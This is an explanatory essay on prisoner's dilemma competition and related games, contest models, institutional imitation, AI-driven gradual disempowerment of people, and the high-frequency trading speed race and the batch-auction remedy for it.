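# How prisoner's dilemma competition reshapes institutions, how AI speeds it up, and what can interrupt it

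## The prisoner's dilemma and the games it is confused with

The prisoner's dilemma is a problem from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each of two sides does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if neither had. Economists and political scientists use it as a model of arms races, price competition and the funding of public goods. In most real contests of this kind, firms, armies and laboratories face the choice again every year, and over time they fit their rules, budgets and staffing to it. Artificial intelligence (AI) can make the next competitive step cheaper and faster, and building AI has become a contest in its own right.

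People also use "prisoner's dilemma" loosely, for almost any rivalry that ends badly. Some of those rivalries have a different structure and need a different remedy.

### Origins and payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to study military strategy. They wanted a hard test of John Nash's idea that players will settle at an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. In January 1950 they had two people play the game a hundred times for pennies. According to *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993), equilibrium play would have earned one player nothing and the other 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents. Flood and Dresher read this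 as evidence against the equilibrium idea. Nash replied that a hundred linked rounds are one long game, in which each player can respond to the other's earlier choices.

The mathematician Albert Tucker invented the story of the prisoners for an audience of Stanford psychologists. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the name did not appear in print until 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

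Game theorists call the two moves "cooperate" and "defect". To defect is to take the competitive step (confess, arm, cut the price), and to cooperate is to hold back from it. Four letters stand for what a player can receive:

- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
- R, the reward, goes to each when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect.
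- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With the customary numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0, one player's payoffs look like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the higher payoff in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates. The other player faces the same numbers, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, and it is the only one.

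This argument doesn't depend on fear or misunderstanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only their own payoffs. A player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

The same dilemma arises in larger groups. Suppose ten people hold 10 coins each, and an organiser triples whatever they put into a common pot and shares it out equally. If everyone contributes all their coins, each person leaves with 30. But contributing 10 coins returns only 3 to the contributor, so each person does better by keeping them, whatever the other nine do. If all ten reason this way, each leaves with only 10.

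### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

Swapping two neighbouring letters in the ordering T > R > P > S produces a different game each time.

| Game | Ordering | What changed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | – | Two shops each gain by undercutting the other, and both lose when both cut prices |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Joint restraint beats defecting alone | Two hunters can catch a stag together, or a hare each alone |
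| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Mutual defection is the worst outcome | Two drivers race head-on, each hoping the other swerves |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both prefer mutual defection to mutual restraint | Two states each want a new missile even if the other gets one too |

(In a stag hunt T and P may also be equal, or in the reverse order.)

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise to cooperate is worthless because either side gains by breaking it, so the payoffs have to change. If an inspector fines a player 3 for defecting against someone who cooperated, T falls from 5 to 2, R becomes the highest payoff, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Both players may still defect, but if each expects the other to cooperate, neither gains by defecting.

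Cooperation in a stag hunt therefore depends on each hunter's assurance that the other will turn up. With the usual payoffs, each hunter gets 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, and nothing for waiting for a stag alone. If a hunter thinks her partner will turn up with probability p, the stag is worth 4p to her and the hare a certain 3, so she should go for the stag only if p is above three quarters. Two people who both want the stag can easily trust each other less than that. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) describes how a hunter who voices a suspicion makes the others likelier to defect, which makes the suspicion more reasonable. It also matters how much a hunter would suffer if her partner let her down. One who will starve without food tonight may take the hare even with a partner she trusts.

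Chicken rewards stubbornness, because if one side convinces the other that it will not give way, the other's best response is to yield. Jervis cites Charles de Gaulle, who threatened to break up the European Common Market and got what he wanted because his partners valued it too much to risk losing it.

Deadlock is the easiest of the three to mistake for a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games defection dominates and each side defects. The games differ only in whether the two sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and their behaviour does not reveal this. In deadlock they do not, so a treaty cannot make them better off. Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) therefore treats "cooperation" as a concept that does not apply to deadlock.

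Governments also get their own payoff matrices wrong. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one as well. Nicholson weighed what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. He favoured building, even though two railways would cancel each other out at considerable expense. Jervis noticed that Nicholson had left out the fourth possibility, that neither side would build, so nobody reading the memorandum could have seen that there was anything to negotiate.

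Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues more broadly that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both usually inadequate models of the international conflicts scholars use them to explain. So it seems wise to treat any such label as a hypothesis about what the parties want. Analysts dispute, for instance, whether the AI race between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma.

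### Playing more than once

Repeating the game can sustain cooperation without changing the payoffs, because players can punish a defection in later rounds. The simplest strategy, now called "grim trigger", is to cooperate until the other side defects, then defect for ever. Nash described it in his comments to Flood and Dresher.

How much the future has to matter follows from a short calculation. Let δ (delta), the discount factor, be the weight a player puts on a payoff one round ahead compared with the same payoff now. It can equally stand for the probability that there will be another round. Against a grim-trigger opponent, cooperating for ever is worth

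R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

Defecting at once brings T this round and P in every later one:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T(1 − δ) + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14, so the player cooperates. At δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so the player defects.

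Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. Suppose δ = 0.9 and each side chooses between grim trigger and constant defection. Two grim-trigger players get 30 each, and two constant defectors get 10 each. If a grim-trigger player faces a constant defector, the defector gets 14 and the other gets 9. These payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt, so even when long-run rivals could sustain cooperation, each still has to believe the other will cooperate. In 1998, James Fearon challenged Oye's argument on a further ground, that each side has more reason to hold out for better terms before signing an agreement that will last a long time.

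In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of the repeated game. The winner, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. The top eight places went to the eight programs that were never the first to defect. Tit for tat won again in a second tournament, against rivals whose designers had all seen the first results. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it came fourteenth of fifty in a close repeat of Axelrod's set-up in the mid-2000s. It also does badly when players make mistakes. If two copies play and one defects by accident, they go on defecting in turn, and over a long game with occasional errors their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25, the same as for players who choose at random. Programs that sometimes cooperate after an opponent's defection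 do better when errors are rare.

In theory, a known last round undermines cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both sides defect there. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so both sides defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But in experiments with many rounds, people tend to cooperate much as they would in an open-ended game, then defect near the end.

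Hidden moves do more practical damage, because players cannot retaliate against what they have not seen. If a cheat collects T for k rounds before the other side finds out, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). In the example, five rounds of undetected cheating raise the required δ from 0.5 to about 0.87. Verification, which lets one side check that another is keeping an agreement, helps by reducing k.

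Cooperation is harder to sustain in a contest for one decisive prize. If T rises from 5 to 41 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold discount factor rises to 0.95. If winning also leaves the loser unable to retaliate, no discount factor is high enough. As Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) write in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, "A nuclear war is fought only once." For such cases, they suggest acting before the decisive round, with each side verifiably giving up some of its options in turn. Jervis had similarly recommended that states break one large transaction into many small ones, so that a single betrayal gains little and does the victim little harm.

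### The security dilemma

Rivals can end up in these games without wanting anything from each other. John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each gathers power to be safe from the rest, which makes the rest less safe, so they prepare for the worst too. Herz called this the security dilemma. Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever the British intended.

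The security dilemma is better understood as something that shapes a game's payoffs than as another game. It makes S, the result of being unarmed beside an armed neighbour, frightening enough that states arm even if they would happily disarm together. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drove the dilemma more than anything else, and that a state able to survive being cheated could wait and see.

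The security dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and states can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. When attack is easier, a state gets more safety from a dollar spent on attacking forces than from a dollar spent on protection, and in a crisis it has reason to strike first. When the two kinds of preparation look alike, a state that wants only to keep what it has buys the same weapons as an aggressor, and its neighbours can't infer its intentions from its arsenal.

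Europe before 1914 came close to that case, though largely in the minds of its leaders, who believed that attackers had the advantage and raced to mobilise. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured defenders. Jervis concluded that if the powers had understood this technology correctly, they could have used it to make themselves secure without threatening one another. His view that offensive advantage is dangerous became the standard one, but *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) uses a formal model of two states to argue that under certain conditions a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes.

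### Working out which game is being played

Real rivals do not come with a matrix, and what they say about their preferences is weak evidence, since a side that wants to race has every reason to say the other forced it to. An observer has to work back from the facts of the case, and six questions help:

- What does one more competitive step gain? If the gain vanishes once everyone has taken the step, the contest may be a prisoner's dilemma. If the step is worth having even then, deadlock is more likely.
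- What does restraint cost a side that holds back alone? A firm that loses a little business can wait for others to follow, while one that would go bankrupt can't.
- Who outside the game pays? In the prisoners' story, as W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* remarks, the only winner is the district attorney. Customers likewise gain when firms fail to cooperate on prices, so what is a trap for the players can be good for everyone else. It can also be much worse for them.
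- What raised the bar, meaning the effort, speed or capability a competitor needs just to keep its present place?
- What did AI change? It might have altered the payoffs, the time available to respond, or how easily one side can see what the other is doing. It might also have changed very little.
- Did anything stop the escalation, and if so, did it work by changing the payoffs or by changing what each side expected of the other?

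## How rivalry turns into rules, budgets and habits

An organisation that competes year after year must keep deciding how much to put into the contest, and the sensible amount depends on what its rivals put in. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a standard model of this decision in 1980. It works like a raffle in which each rival buys as many tickets as it likes, nobody gets a refund, and one ticket wins the whole prize.

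### The Tullock contest and the rising bar

Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each unit of effort costs c. A rival that supplies x units out of a total of X wins with probability x/X and can expect a profit of

Vx/X − cx.

It gains by adding effort until the last unit brings in only what it cost, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = c. Identical rivals all supply the same amount, so X = nx, and the condition becomes

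x = V(n − 1) / (n²c).

When two rivals compete for a prize of 100 and each unit they supply costs 1, each supplies 25 units, wins half the time and nets 25 on average. If each supplied one unit instead, each would still win half the time but would net 49 on average. But if one supplies 25 units and the other supplies one, the first nets 71 on average and the second nets 3. If 1 and 25 units are the only choices, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma.

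If AI cuts the unit cost from 1 to 0.1, each rival supplies 250 units instead of 25, still spends 25 and still wins half the time. But a rival that kept supplying 25 units would now win only one time in eleven.

Neither side can safely refuse the cheap method. If only one adopts it, then in the equilibrium for unequal costs the adopter has a 10 in 11 chance of winning and makes a profit of about 83, while the other makes less than 1. If both adopt it, each makes 25, as before. If the method also costs 5 to install, each makes only 20 when both adopt it. Each side still does better by adopting it, whatever the other does.

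Cheap methods may also bring in new contestants. With a prize of 100, the formula gives:

| Rivals | Effort each at c = 1 | Effort each at c = 0.1 | Total spending | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 250 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 187.5 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 90 | 1 |

Each contestant spends less as the field grows, but total spending is V(n − 1)/n, which climbs towards the full value of the prize.

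Contestants with high costs may drop out. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) shows that when three rivals value the prize equally, the one with the highest unit cost stays out if that cost exceeds the other two combined. For example, if two firms each cut their unit cost to 0.1 and the third is still at 1, the third does best by supplying nothing.

People in laboratory contests bid more than game theory predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies and found significant overbidding in 28, with a median excess of 72%. In one experiment the excess was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. In several studies the average participant lost money.

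The model assumes a fixed prize, but losers in a research race may still produce something useful, and Sheremeta notes that a planner might want more effort there. The formula also leaves out the people who have to read, check or live with ten times as many units of effort. It measures the volume of effort but not its quality. The model's contestants stay the same throughout, while real organisations grow, shrink, hire and rewrite their rules.

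### Selection and the argument over Moloch

Selection can change an industry even if no firm changes its behavior. If firms that skimp on testing grow, and firms that don't shrink or close, the typical firm becomes one that skimps. The online essay *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* describes a model of this from evolutionary game theory. Each member of a large population either always cooperates or always defects. Members meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each type's share of the population rises or falls with its earnings.

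Let x be the share of cooperators. With the customary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 1 + 4x. The share of cooperators then changes at the rate

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x),

which is negative for every mixture of the two types. Run the process in yearly steps, starting with 90 cooperators in every hundred. They make up less than half the population after four years and less than 1% after eight, and the average payoff falls from 2.9 to 1.0. Defectors out-earn cooperators in every one of those years, and they still finish with less than the cooperators had at the start.

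In the model, a practice can spread without anyone calculating its advantage. If a firm skimps on testing because its founder hates paperwork, the practice will spread just as fast as if the firm had worked out the advantage.

The essay offers this as a reading of Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a blog post that many people in AI safety cite when they write about races. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch is a god who devours people. In what Alexander calls a multipolar trap, one competitor can "throw some other value under the bus" to get ahead, and the others do the same or die out. Everyone ends up roughly where they started, but the value is gone. His examples include rats on a crowded island who give up art to survive, and companies that can't afford to pay a fair wage. Ruby and Ravid's *Moloch* gives the more everyday example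 of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with one another, without any increase in grant money.

According to the essay, an ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit Alexander's own summaries of Moloch, though many readers took Moloch as a colourful name for collective action problems in general. Two prisoners who both confess get longer sentences, but no rival replaces them and nothing keeps getting worse. The evolutionary version of the game fits better because it is a process, which is what Alexander describes.

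Richard Ngo replied that Alexander's Moloch isn't a force. He sees failure to coordinate as the default until people build institutions that prevent it, much as disease is the default until somebody finds a cure. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander assumed completely selfish behaviour, and that niceness could win even at 95% selfishness. In his essay, Alexander explains the cooperation we see by arguing that it depends on a temporary surplus, as sea creatures depend on a sunken whale, and that technology will eventually use the surplus up. This is hard to test, because a defender can call any period of cooperation temporary, however long it lasts.

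The model's weakest assumption is probably that members meet at random. Firms choose their suppliers, and scientists choose their co-authors. If a fraction *a* of meetings pair like with like and the rest are random, then with the same payoffs, cooperators out-earn defectors at every mixture once *a* is above one half. Memory of earlier rounds can also protect cooperation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes models in which a small fraction of unconditional cooperators, who could be software agents, stabilises cooperation among everyone else, though this depends on how strong selection is. Alexander put his hope in a "Gardener", a single power that would optimise for human values, but the evolutionary models allow for smaller remedies.

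### Imitation

Universities, ministries and armies rarely close, so selection acts on them slowly, but they can copy one another within a budget year. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. The "iron cage" was the sociologist Max Weber's name for bureaucracy, which he feared controlled people so efficiently that nobody would be able to escape it. DiMaggio and Powell thought that bureaucracy still had this hold but that its cause had changed.

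They named the convergence institutional isomorphism and described three routes to it. In the coercive route, an organisation with power over others, such as a government or a large customer, demands a particular procedure. In the mimetic route, managers who don't know what works copy someone who seems successful. In the normative route, people with the same professional training bring the same ideas to every employer.

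Rivalry explains only some of an institution's rules, budgets and habits. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive marketplace as the driver of bureaucratisation. A hospital that buys an AI system because other hospitals have bought one may be trying to win patients, or it may just want to look like a proper hospital. The difference matters for stopping a race, because a habit that rests on professional training or a funder's conditions can outlast the competition that started it. Training and funding conditions can also spread restraint, since a profession can adopt a safety procedure as readily as a reckless one.

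### Targets, bonuses and promotions

Organisations often base their own rules on what their rivals do. Suppose two agencies each have a rule that their budget must exceed the other's by 5%, and one of them starts at 100. If they take turns adjusting their budgets, the tenth adjustment produces a budget of 163. If each rule had instead required a budget 5% below the other's, the tenth adjustment would have produced a budget of 60. Neither rule refers to what the money is for. This is the simplest form of institutional drift, in which each step follows the rules but nobody decides on the result.

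Ranking also makes each contestant try harder. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, studied Tullock contests in which relative success determines who survives. With n contestants, effort settles at n/(n − 1) times its ordinary equilibrium level. If two rivals compete for a prize of 100 at a unit cost of 1, each spends 50 instead of the ordinary 25, and their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

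This happens because each unit of effort also lowers the other side's chance of winning. A manager who cares about profit stops at 25 units, where one more unit no longer pays for itself. A manager whose bonus depends on the gap between the two firms counts the rival's loss as a gain and continues to 50. With ten firms the difference is slight, 10 units against 9, because the damage is spread across nine competitors and the manager gains only a little on each. Relative targets therefore do most of their harm when only two firms compete.

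Gu and colleagues also draw on an older result that contestants put in the same effort whether they are selected for relative success or deliberately pursue it. A bonus scheme that rewards relative success can therefore produce in one year the effort that would otherwise emerge only after many rounds of firms failing. When entry has a fee, contestants under relative selection enter at least as readily as ordinary ones, and their combined spending can exceed the prize.

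Promotion can push in the same direction. In an experiment Sheremeta ran, more than 40% of participants paid to compete for a prize worth nothing, and those who bid more for it also tended to bid more when the prize was real. If one of these keen bidders bids 43 for a prize worth 100, against someone who bids the equilibrium 25, the keen bidder wins 63% of the time. If half of a company's recruits are keen and it fills each level of management through contests like this, about three quarters of those who have won four promotions will be keen. The keen bidder also nets more on average than the restrained one, 20 against 12, although two restrained bidders would have netted 25 each.

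That calculation only illustrates how the mechanism could work. The participants bid small sums in a laboratory, the two kinds of bid were modestly correlated (0.31), and a company can promote people for other reasons.

### The name of the game

People's beliefs about what game they are playing may affect whether they cooperate more than their character does. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American students play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. The rules and payoffs were the same for everyone, but some heard it called the "Community Game" and others the "Wall Street Game". In the first round, about two thirds of the Community Game players cooperated, compared with about one third of the Wall Street Game players. Mitchell Hamline's *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), written for a classroom version, adds that most Wall Street players also finished with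 fewer points. The researchers had also asked people who knew the participants to predict who would cooperate, and these predictions failed to distinguish cooperators from defectors. This is some evidence against putting too much weight on who gets promoted.

The game's name seems to affect choices by changing what players expect of each other. *Investigating Dishonesty* reports that the effect vanishes when the players take turns and the second can see what the first has done. The second player then doesn't need to guess the first's move from the name. This also suggests that many participants weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, given how they valued the outcomes, because in a true one their beliefs about the other player wouldn't affect their choice. People who want to cooperate if the other player does are in something closer to a stag hunt, and for them a word such as "race" in a strategy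 document can be enough to change their choice.

### Whether AI removes a restraint

So far, all these processes have acted on organisations that need people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this need has been a hidden restraint on institutions. Companies have needed workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. Even a badly run institution therefore had reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens if AI can do the work for less. Rivalry gives firms and states a motive to replace people with AI, because those that keep people on for their own sake pay more than those that don't.

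Their closest comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil or other resource revenue and can neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. People would still vote and choose what to buy, but those choices would have less influence. A conference version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that losses in one area feed losses in others, since economic power shapes both politics and culture. No AI system has to seize control for this to happen. In Alexander's terms, the value that competitors sacrifice is their dependence on human beings.

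The process could begin with ordinary decisions. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models people who choose how much work to hand to AI and how carefully to check it. Each person may choose the level of checking that suits them, but together they can wear down the standards of accuracy they all rely on. Hila treats the result as a prisoner's dilemma that becomes hard to leave, and argues that institutional norms about checking can prevent it. The argument is theoretical, but the process it describes requires neither malice nor very advanced AI.

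Competition can also reward reliability, so not every race ends at the bottom. A bank whose software loses deposits will lose customers, and in a Tullock contest where rivals put their effort into reducing errors, rivalry produces fewer errors. This holds where buyers can see quality and suffer from the lack of it. It is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, who worry less about AI breaking down than about whom it serves. An insurer's system, for example, could be perfectly reliable at refusing claims. Competition rewards serving whoever has money or power to offer.

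In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks it implausible that a society would slide to catastrophe without serious opposition, because people notice what is happening to them, form coalitions and fight back. He adds that people also react to what they expect, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail. Conflict over AI might therefore begin before the AI that people fear exists.

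The objection exposes a real gap, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Strikes and tax revolts work because employers need labour and governments need revenue, and Kulveit and colleagues expect both needs to shrink. Resistance therefore has far more bargaining power if it begins while institutions still rely on people.

Law is the strongest tool available in that period because it can bind all the rivals at once. For the two contestants whose unit cost fell to 0.1, a tax of 0.9 per unit would reduce each side's effort from 250 units back to 25. Each would still spend 25, but 22.5 of that would go to the treasury, where voters have some say over its use. A legal cap of 10 units each would instead cut each side's spending to 1 and leave the odds at one half. DiMaggio and Powell's coercive route works this way, with the state making the organizations in a field alike.

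A legislature can do this only to rivals within its jurisdiction, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to face the same pressure from other governments. If one country's tax raises its firms' costs back to the old level and a competing country has no such tax, the taxed firms have the same one-in-eleven chance as the rival that refused the cheap method.

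## High-frequency trading, where competition only raised the speed required

High-frequency trading firms compete to react first to new information, using computers that buy and sell securities within a fraction of a second. Exchanges can keep a timed record of every message they receive, so economists have measured this race unusually closely. An exchange could end the race on its own market by changing one rule, without waiting for a legislature.

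Automation drove this race long before today's AI models existed. Exchanges give priority to the best price, and then to whoever offered it first, a rule that dates from human trading floors. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) point out in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* that computers apply time priority much more literally than people do. A computer can rank two messages that arrive a few millionths of a second apart, so it is worth paying to be that much faster.

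### How a quote gets sniped

Most exchanges run a continuous limit order book, a list of outstanding offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Firms called liquidity providers post offers both to buy and to sell, and earn the gap between the two prices, called the spread. The exchange handles incoming messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

Suppose a liquidity provider offers to sell 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks an American stock index, at $100.01 each. Futures on the same index jump in Chicago, and every trading firm sees at the same moment that the fund's shares are now worth $100.10, which makes the offer a stale quote. The liquidity provider sends a message to cancel it, while nine other firms send orders to buy. If a buyer's message arrives first, that firm gains $90 and the liquidity provider loses $90. Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage. If all ten firms are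 equally fast, the liquidity provider loses the race nine times in ten.

Liquidity providers pass this cost on to investors. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) modelled how in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Suppose the fund's value always jumps by 10 cents, and four investors each trade one share between jumps. In the model, the liquidity provider then sets its prices 2 cents either side of the true value. The four investors pay it 8 cents in total, and whoever snipes it gains 8 cents, the jump minus the 2-cent margin. With ten firms, the liquidity provider loses an average of 7.2 cents per jump to sniping and keeps 0.8 cents. Each of the nine snipers also averages 0.8 cents.

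In the model, no firm would gain by switching roles, and firms keep joining until their earnings just cover the cost of being fast. Budish (2023) concludes from this in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* that investors ultimately pay for everything trading firms spend on speed.

### A shorter window and the same prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim studied how the race had developed, using exchange data from 2005 to 2011. They compared two securities that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. The two prices move almost in step over a minute or an hour but barely move together over very short periods. In 2011 the median correlation between their returns was 0.09 over ten milliseconds (thousandths of a second) and below 0.01 over one millisecond.

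Whenever one price moved before the other, a trader could buy the cheaper security and sell the more expensive one. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. Competition did not use up the opportunities. In Budish and colleagues' words, the race "just continually raises the bar for capturing them." The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility, averaging about a thousand a day, and together they were worth roughly $75 million a year.

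Firms spent heavily to keep up. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Trading firms reportedly paid as much as $300,000 a month to use it (Romero, 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). By 2013 microwave links had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds, so firms still using the cable had fallen behind.

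Budish, Cramton and Shim call this "a prisoner's dilemma built directly into the market design." Suppose ten equally fast firms share a prize of 100 a year, and a faster connection costs 8. If nobody buys it, each firm makes 10. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and makes 92, while the others make nothing. If all ten buy it, they are equally fast again and make 2 each. Buying pays better whatever the others do, but all ten are better off if none of them buys than if they all do. The race is also positional, and harsher than the Tullock contest, in which a rival that puts in less effort still wins sometimes.

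The race may affect how firms write software as well as what they buy. Error checks slow a trading program down, so a firm has a reason to leave them out. Budish, Cramton and Shim list this among the arguments for changing the market, though they did not measure it.

### What the London messages revealed

Data on one pair of securities could not establish what the race costs overall. Ordinary market data are of little use because they omit the failed attempts needed to identify a race. So Britain's financial regulator obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records from nine weeks in 2015. They covered the 350 largest British companies and contained about 2.2 billion messages, each timed as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's system.

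Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill counted an event as a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed. Either all the participants were trying to take an offer, or some were trying to take it while others were trying to cancel it.

The hundred largest stocks averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute. The winner's most common margin over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). About 22% of trading volume in these stocks took place in races. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. They did about 80% of the taking but supplied only 42% of the offers taken, so on balance they were sniping everyone else.

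The average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading outside races, the profits equaled a tax of 0.53 basis points, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing this tax would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. Extrapolated to stock markets worldwide, the profits come to about $5 billion a year.

That last figure is the least certain, because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to the whole world. It also depends on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The global estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for windows between 50 microseconds and 3 milliseconds. An industry lobbyist had called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth", and the writer Michael Lewis had called the market "rigged". Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill see some truth in both views, because the tax is negligible for a household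 saving for retirement but matters to a pension fund that trades billions.

Defenders of fast trading argue that it made markets cheaper to use. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. But most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people. The later race was between computers. Budish, Cramton and Shim accept that spreads did not widen with high-frequency trading, but argue that they are wider than they need to be. Companies report earnings about once a quarter, or every 8 billion milliseconds, so it is hard to see who gains when a price adjusts after 7 milliseconds instead of 97.

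### Batch auctions

Their remedy, the frequent batch auction, divides the trading day into short intervals. In each interval, perhaps a tenth of a second long, the exchange collects sealed orders, treats them as simultaneous, and fills them at the single price where supply meets demand.

This makes a small speed advantage nearly worthless. Suppose one firm sees news a millisecond before another, and the exchange holds an auction every second. If the news arrives in the middle of the interval, both firms have plenty of time to respond. The faster firm benefits only if the news arrives so late that it can still get an order in and its rival can't, which happens about one time in a thousand.

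Even then, several fast firms will usually have seen the same news. In the earlier example, nine firms want shares that are worth $100.10 but offered at $100.01. In a continuous market, the first to arrive gets them for $100.01. In an auction, a firm that bids $100.05 loses to one that bids $100.06, and the bidding pushes the price up towards $100.10. The liquidity provider with the stale quote then sells at close to the true value and loses almost nothing. This depends on the firms bidding against one another, and pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high might not do that.

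No trader has to promise restraint or trust others to show it. In the ten-firm example, a millisecond's advantage would be worth at most 0.1 a year and would still cost 8, so even a selfish firm would not buy it. The exchange's computers apply the rule, so nobody needs to monitor the traders.

But batching removes the prize, so the firms would not get the 10 each they could have had through mutual restraint. In the model, the savings go to investors through narrower spreads. The fastest firms therefore have good reason to oppose batching, while most investors lose too little on each trade to campaign for it.

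### Exchanges that sell speed

Exchanges make money from the race too. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) found in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that American stock exchanges charged an average trading fee of a hundredth of a cent per share on each side of a trade. The exchanges earned several times more from fast data feeds and from renting space for traders' computers beside their own. These services brought in $675 million to $790 million in 2015, and an estimated $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022. Competition keeps trading fees low because the same shares trade on every exchange. It does much less to hold down the price of speed, because only Nasdaq can rent out the space next to Nasdaq's machines.

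According to the model, an exchange that switched to batch auctions alone would attract traders with better prices and could charge a higher fee. Other exchanges would then copy it, competition would push fees back down, and none of them could sell speed any longer. The exchanges are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma of their own, in which switching is defection. Because they play it repeatedly, they can all keep from switching, which keeps the traders' race going.

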